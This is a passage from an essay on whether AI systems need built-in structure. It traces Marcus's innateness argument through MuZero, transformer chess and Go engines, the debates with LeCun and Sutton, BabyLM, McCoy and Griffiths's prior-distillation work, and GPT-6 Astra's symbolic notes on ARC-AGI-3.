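DeepMind soon removed most of the rules in a system called MuZero, presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). AlphaZero's search had used the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero's search used a learned model for all three. One part of the model turned the current position into a set of numbers called a hidden state. Another predicted the next hidden state after a possible move, along with any immediate reward, and a third predicted good moves and the likely result. The hidden state only had to make these predictions accurate, so it did not have to look like a board.

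MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same method beat the previous best system on 42 of 57 Atari games. In Marcus's terms, r shrank (or k, if rules count as knowledge), and a model learned from experience took its place. The algorithms hardly changed. MuZero still used convolutional networks and tree search, with 800 simulations per move in board games. It also still received the list of legal moves for the actual position, though not for the positions it simulated during search.

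MuZero counts against Marcus's expectation about combining board games and Atari, because it handled both with less game knowledge than AlphaZero. However, DeepMind used the same method to train a separate player for each game, and changed some settings, such as the number of simulations.

The results also support him on tree search, even for games where he thought it had little value. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version without search on Ms. Pac-Man, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

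### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess with no search during play. It took each position as a string of 77 characters, scored every legal move and played the highest-scoring one. The researchers gave it no information about which squares were next to each other. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level.

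The researchers also ran a tournament between programs, whose ratings are on a different scale from the one for games against people:

| Program | Search during play | Tournament Elo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1,992 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2,299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2,418 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 |
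| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2,711 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 |

Both a and r shrank here, and an enormous amount of experience replaced them. But that experience consisted of 15.3 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, which would have taken one processor about 8,864 days to produce. The transformer learned to approximate the results of a search that somebody else had programmed, and it remained weaker than Stockfish.

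The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. Stockfish also has more built-in structure than Lc0. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes it as relying on classical search and handcrafted evaluation, with a neural network added recently.

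Leela's BT4 network can play at grandmaster level without search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), but it too learned from games played with tree search. Leela's developers were still improving the search in spring 2026 (Jung, *Lc0 Status Update*, 2026).

### Chess and Go without convolution

Convolution has proved easier to replace. In a footnote, Marcus wrote that he would be "astonished" if DeepMind could match its Go results in comparable training time without convolution "or something doing similar work".

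The main alternative is the transformer, which can relate any part of its input directly to any other. Google researchers applied it to images in 2020 with the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches. When trained on about a million images, it did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks, and it caught up only with much larger collections, of up to 300 million. The vision transformer therefore had a smaller r than the convolutional networks, and extra experience made up for the difference.

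In chess, by contrast, convolution had limited the programs. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that a convolutional network passes information between neighbouring squares, so it needs at least seven steps to connect opposite corners, a distance a bishop can cross in one move. Leela's first transformer roughly equalled its best convolutional network with less than half the parameters and computation. By February 2024, BT4 was 270 Elo points stronger than that convolutional network without search, and still used fewer parameters and less computation.

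Some of this improvement came from new built-in structure. The Lc0 team gave each pair of squares its own adjustable number, which affects how much weight the network's attention gives one square when processing the other. This made the network play as if it were 50 per cent larger. The designers knew that distance in chess depends on how the pieces move, but they did not enter the moves. The network learned those from games, and most of its attention units came to follow the movement of a particular piece. The added component doesn't assume translational invariance, one of Marcus's ten items, because every pair of squares has a separate number.

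In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) measured how much such choices matter by comparing three ways of representing position in a small network. The best predicted moves with 59.27 per cent accuracy and the simplest with 57.44 per cent. Doubling the network's size produced a smaller gain, of roughly 1.5 points. They conclude that domain-specific structure can largely replace scale. That supports Marcus's positive argument, although the structure is slight and the network still has to learn most of the chess.

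Go programs have now made the same change. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes a network that uses a standard image transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional core. *Adversarial policies in Go* puts that network just short of superhuman strength when it searches 32,768 positions per move. In 2026 KataGo released its own transformer design. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that this design gives significantly stronger analysis with the same amount of search and at nearly the same speed.

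These results do not strictly refute the footnote. A transformer applies many of the same weights at every point on the board, which may count as "something doing similar work". The results also do not compare two programs trained from scratch for equally long. KataGo's public training run had already produced more than 95 million games since 2020. But Marcus also called convolution "the prior that has made the field of deep learning work", which is now out of date. His remark that tree search is vital for game playing has held up much better.

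KataGo also offers some of the best evidence that extra structure helps. Wu told Go Magic that DeepMind had left out game-specific improvements to keep its research simple. He found many easy gains by designing for Go, although some people had concluded from DeepMind's work that it was best to add nothing. One gain came from letting the network combine information from the whole board within a single layer. The same KataGo network can also play on many board sizes and under different rules, whereas Marcus had complained that DeepMind's programs might need retraining for each new board.

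Despite their strength, the programs still don't reliably grasp some simple concepts. KataGo and other leading programs misjudge groups of stones that form a closed loop, and a transformer version built to test whether convolution was the cause had the same weakness. Wu says people usually understand such groups after a few examples, while the networks need a great many. Adding hand-made positions to the training data has fixed most cases, but he says nobody knows how to make the networks fully reliable with such groups.

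## The disputes with LeCun, Sutton and others, and the evidence from language models

Marcus presented his ten items in a debate against Yann LeCun at New York University on 5 October 2017. LeCun taught there and led AI research at Facebook. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness titled the event *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* and described Marcus's side as wanting much more innate, domain-specific machinery. That is not quite his view, since many of his ten items are not specific to any domain.

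The philosopher David Chalmers, who moderated, pressed LeCun about the list. LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate in an AI system and, by Marcus's account, suggested no others. Marcus later replied by quoting LeCun's 1989 paper on convolution, where LeCun had written that a network could not generalise well on real problems unless "some a priori knowledge about the task is built into the system". Convolution builds in one of the ten items. The quotation shows that LeCun once put more weight on built-in knowledge, but he could consistently say that networks needed more of it in 1989, when data and computing power were scarce, than they do now.

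LeCun explained his reasons in February 2018, in a discussion at Stanford with the computational linguist Christopher Manning. According to Abigail See (2018), who moderated it, Manning called structure a "necessary good" and LeCun called it a "necessary evil". LeCun argued that any built-in assumption is wrong for some of the data and may soon be out of date. He guessed that convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years. He also thought that structure mostly makes training easier, and that a similar network without it would work as well after longer training. His example was the brain, which has no built-in convolution but still learns to detect edges.

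Transformers that play chess and Go support his guess about convolution. The brain is a weaker example, because much of the visual cortex forms before an animal sees anything. The importance of built-in structure also depends on how much longer training takes without it. Structure that halves the experience a learner needs is a convenience, but if learning without it would take more than a lifetime's experience, a child could not do without it, even if a system trained in a data centre could.

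LeCun wanted to keep some innate structure. He and Manning agreed that reward should ideally be innate, so that a system learns by trying to predict the world, without outside labels. In Marcus's formula, innate reward belongs under *a*, the term for innate algorithms.

### What LeCun's world models take for granted

Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in which LeCun, then at Meta, said he wanted to build systems that learn a world model from sensory input such as video, keep a consistent memory and plan actions to fulfil an objective. His main design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), trains a network to predict a compressed description of the missing part of an image or video rather than every pixel.

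The designers of such a system give it a memory, a planner and an objective, and choose what kind of prediction it will train on. The system has to learn what is in the world and how it behaves, including objects, paths and causality, which are on Marcus's list of ten items. LeCun's designs do build in something like one item on the list, the capacity for cost-benefit analysis, because the planner compares possible outcomes with an objective.

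Marcus and LeCun now agree that large language models are not the route to human-like intelligence. LeCun said so in a lecture in April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). By then he had left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMI raised about $1 billion. In *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus complains that he made the same criticism in 2019 and that LeCun dismissed it at the time as a "rearguard action".

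Marcus and LeCun still differ over world models. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Marcus writes that a world model must contain explicit knowledge about time, space, causality, objects and people, in a form that a program can look up and reason with. He thinks LeCun's JEPA will produce only another opaque neural network. This objection is about the form of the knowledge rather than whether it is learned or built in, since a system could learn explicit symbols and designers could build in something opaque.

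In December 2019, Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Marcus argued for hybrids of neural networks and symbol manipulation, while Bengio hoped to get reasoning from neural networks alone. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus made world models one of four priorities and treated innateness as just one part of a larger case for hybrid, or "neurosymbolic", systems. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Belle and Marcus still call such systems the most promising path.

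### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against building human knowledge into AI systems. His argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the falling cost of computation. The available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a longer period, far more computing power becomes available. Sutton argues that search and learning can use it, and that they overtake systems built on human knowledge, which are often too complicated to benefit.

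Sutton gives four examples of general methods outperforming built-in human knowledge. A computer using massive search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features. Sutton concludes that designers should stop building in simple ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and build in only the methods that can discover such things. He would therefore leave out several of Marcus's ten items.

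Marcus's best example of innate structure from board games is AlphaZero's tree search, which Sutton would also accept because he counts search as one of the two general methods worth building in. They don't disagree about what DeepMind's programmers did. Sutton rejects built-in content about a particular domain.

Sutton's examples show a historical pattern, which can have exceptions. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, also relied on a hand-tuned method for evaluating positions. Leela's position numbers and KataGo's whole-board layers made those programs stronger, even though both also used a great deal of computation. Sutton concedes that knowledge and computation need not conflict, and says only that they tend to in practice. His argument is also about which methods win eventually, when computation and experience are plentiful, so it applies less to a learner with a fixed supply of experience,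 such as a child.

In *Game over for pure LLMs* (2025), Marcus calls Sutton's essay "truly great" but "overstated, and fatally flawed". He was about to present his objections at the Royal Society when Sutton criticised language models on a podcast. Marcus said that Sutton now sounded exactly like him, and Sutton responded by publicly crediting Marcus with making the case early.

Marcus and Sutton reached a similar verdict on language models for nearly opposite reasons. Marcus notes that he prefers neurosymbolic methods and "innate constraints", while Sutton puts more weight on reinforcement learning. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continually from their own experience "rather than from us", in the words of Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He objects that language models depend too much on what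 people already know. This objection repeats his bitter lesson and does not support building in more of that knowledge.

### Learning grammar from a child's share of words

Nativists have traditionally considered language their strongest case. In his "poverty of the stimulus" argument, Chomsky claims that the speech children hear does not contain enough information to determine the grammar they learn, so some of that information must be innate. Large language models start with no rules of grammar but learn to write grammatical sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* (2026) treats this as a possibility proof. On this view, it shows that some learner can acquire a certain ability from text, which undermines the strongest nativist claims, but it does not show that children learn the same way.

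The obvious difficulty is the amount of text the models train on. The encyclopedia cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, so a ten-year-old has heard at most about 70 million. Recent large models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Even ten trillion would be more than 100,000 times what the child has heard.

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train good models on much less text, with limits of 10 million or 100 million words in the main tracks. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes a scientific aim as well as an engineering one, since the closer a model's conditions are to a child's, the more we can learn about people from experiments on the model. The entries so far show that a model can learn some parts of grammar without a huge amount of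 text. The encyclopedia still describes the results as preliminary, but encouraging for both sides.

The winners have mostly improved the training procedure. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner for language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by predicting hidden words, and its pattern of hiding them changed during training. This improves learning without building in any rule of grammar, which fits the empiricist view. But the comparison with children remains inexact. Models may go through the text ten times, so an entry in the larger track can process a billion words in all, and the rules set no limit on computation. Children, however, can see what people are talking about and get answers when they speak, while the standard tracks provide only text.

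Nativists can also question whether the networks are neutral learners. A transformer's attention mechanism is good at connecting words that are far apart, which grammar often requires. In a related test, published in 2024, Kallini and colleagues trained models on "impossible" languages, with rules no human language has, such as reversing every sentence. The models learned these less readily than languages that follow human rules. This makes the models look more like people, but it complicates using them as evidence against nativism, because they may have some of the biases that nativists attribute to children. Empiricists then have to show that those biases are general, such as a bias toward compact descriptions, and not specific to language.

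Gabe Dupre, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, raises a deeper doubt. Chomsky's argument is about the rules people know, and a model might produce the right sentences without using those rules. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that models make so few grammatical errors that they are the best theory of language available, and that linguists should give up rules the models don't need. Neither argument settles what innate structure, if any, children use to learn language.

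### Putting a prior in by training

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), McCoy and Griffiths tried to give a network a strong prior without building symbols into its design. They started with an existing symbolic model that builds artificial languages from simple operations, such as joining two strings or repeating one, and favours languages with short definitions. One such language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on.

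They then used meta-learning. In each round they drew a language from the symbolic model, trained a copy of the network on some of the language's strings and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network so that its next copy would learn that language better. After many rounds, the network had starting weights suited to learning simple, rule-governed languages from little data.

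McCoy and Griffiths tested the specially trained network on 56 languages that were not in its training data, and it learned them from nearly as few examples as a purely symbolic learner. An identical network without the special training needed about ten times as many. They then trained both networks on 8.5 million words spoken by parents to their children, an amount a child might hear in one to four years. The specially trained network did better on recursion, in which a phrase contains another phrase of the same kind, and on priming, in which one sentence affects what a listener expects next.

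This result supports Marcus's view that strong assumptions help when data are scarce. It counts against the idea that those assumptions have to be built into the machine's architecture as symbols, since both networks had the same architecture. But the designers wrote the symbolic operations by hand and passed them on through the training examples. McCoy and Griffiths use meta-learning as a tool and do not claim that people got their biases that way.

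*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network learned much less than it seems to have. The original test looked only at each language's 25 most frequent strings, many of which appear in training. Well and colleagues instead tested whether the network could identify when a string should end in a language where each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs.

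| Training strings | Largest n in training | Largest n the network got right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

The symbolic learner gets every n right once it has found the rule. The network handled strings well beyond those in its training data, unlike Marcus's copying network, which failed on 1111. But it never learned to count in general, and 10,000 times as much data did not help. This type of network can represent a counter, so the failure came from how it learned. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer on each language, it also began to overfit, doing worse on new strings as it fitted the training strings more closely.

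They conclude that the procedure only gives the network a good starting point and doesn't install a true Bayesian prior, which would keep influencing learning throughout. That distinction is important in statistics but matters less for innateness, because a useful starting point that exists before a learner encounters any English is innate structure in Marcus's sense. The result in the table is more damaging to McCoy and Griffiths, because the network failed to learn an operation over variables.

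### GPT-6 Astra and symbols that nobody built in

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that did very well on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark, from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two leading models scored under 1 per cent earlier in the year, and that they often failed because they understood what a single action did but got the wider rules of the game wrong.

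ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores for Astra, each with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. In a run with the latter, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed similar scores for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (99.09 per cent) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (97.72 per cent).

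Marcus was more interested in Astra's notes than in its scores. Astra had invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, which control did what and which moves to make next. One note listed the turn number and the player's coordinates, inventory and direction. These were explicit symbols for objects and states, and Astra updated them as it played.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models. He had said something similar about other systems in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). He also called his view of Astra very tentative. He wanted to know how robust the ability was and how the system worked, and he expected it to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

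The notes are good evidence that symbols are useful, but weaker evidence that a system needs them. Under the Standard harness, a model can remember things only by writing them down, so some kind of notation was almost inevitable. Astra did even better when it could keep its hidden reasoning, whose form outsiders cannot see.

The result is awkward for Marcus's case for innateness. In games it had never seen, Astra handled several things on his list, including objects, locations and operations over variables. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody gave it a module for them. If it acquired the ability in training, Marcus was right that a capable system would use symbolic models but wrong that designers would have to build them in. In his post, he claims vindication only on the first point and does not mention innateness.

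Marcus could reply that people supplied plenty of structure anyway, since Astra's designers chose its architecture. If it is a transformer, as most language models are, its attention mechanism already helps it handle variables. That counts as innate structure, but it is very general, and both LeCun and Sutton could accept it.

Tools and the software around a model, called the harness, also affect results. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and it wrote its own maze solver and a program to predict how guards would move. It wrote these in a programming language, which is a symbol system that people designed. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* shows that the harness made a large difference for an earlier model. But Astra reached 62.7 per cent with the plainest harness, so outside help explains only part of its success.

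The strongest part of the reply is the point about training data. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including algebra, computer code and descriptions of games. Astra did not have to discover that a letter can stand for a player or a pair of numbers for a place, because people had already written this down. But text counts as experience in Marcus's own formula, so making this reply means giving up the claim that designers must build the structure in. It can still be used to defend his view of children, who learn to talk without reading any of that material. The kind of system LeCun wants, trained mostly on video, would be a cleaner test because it would have to arrive at symbols without copying ours.
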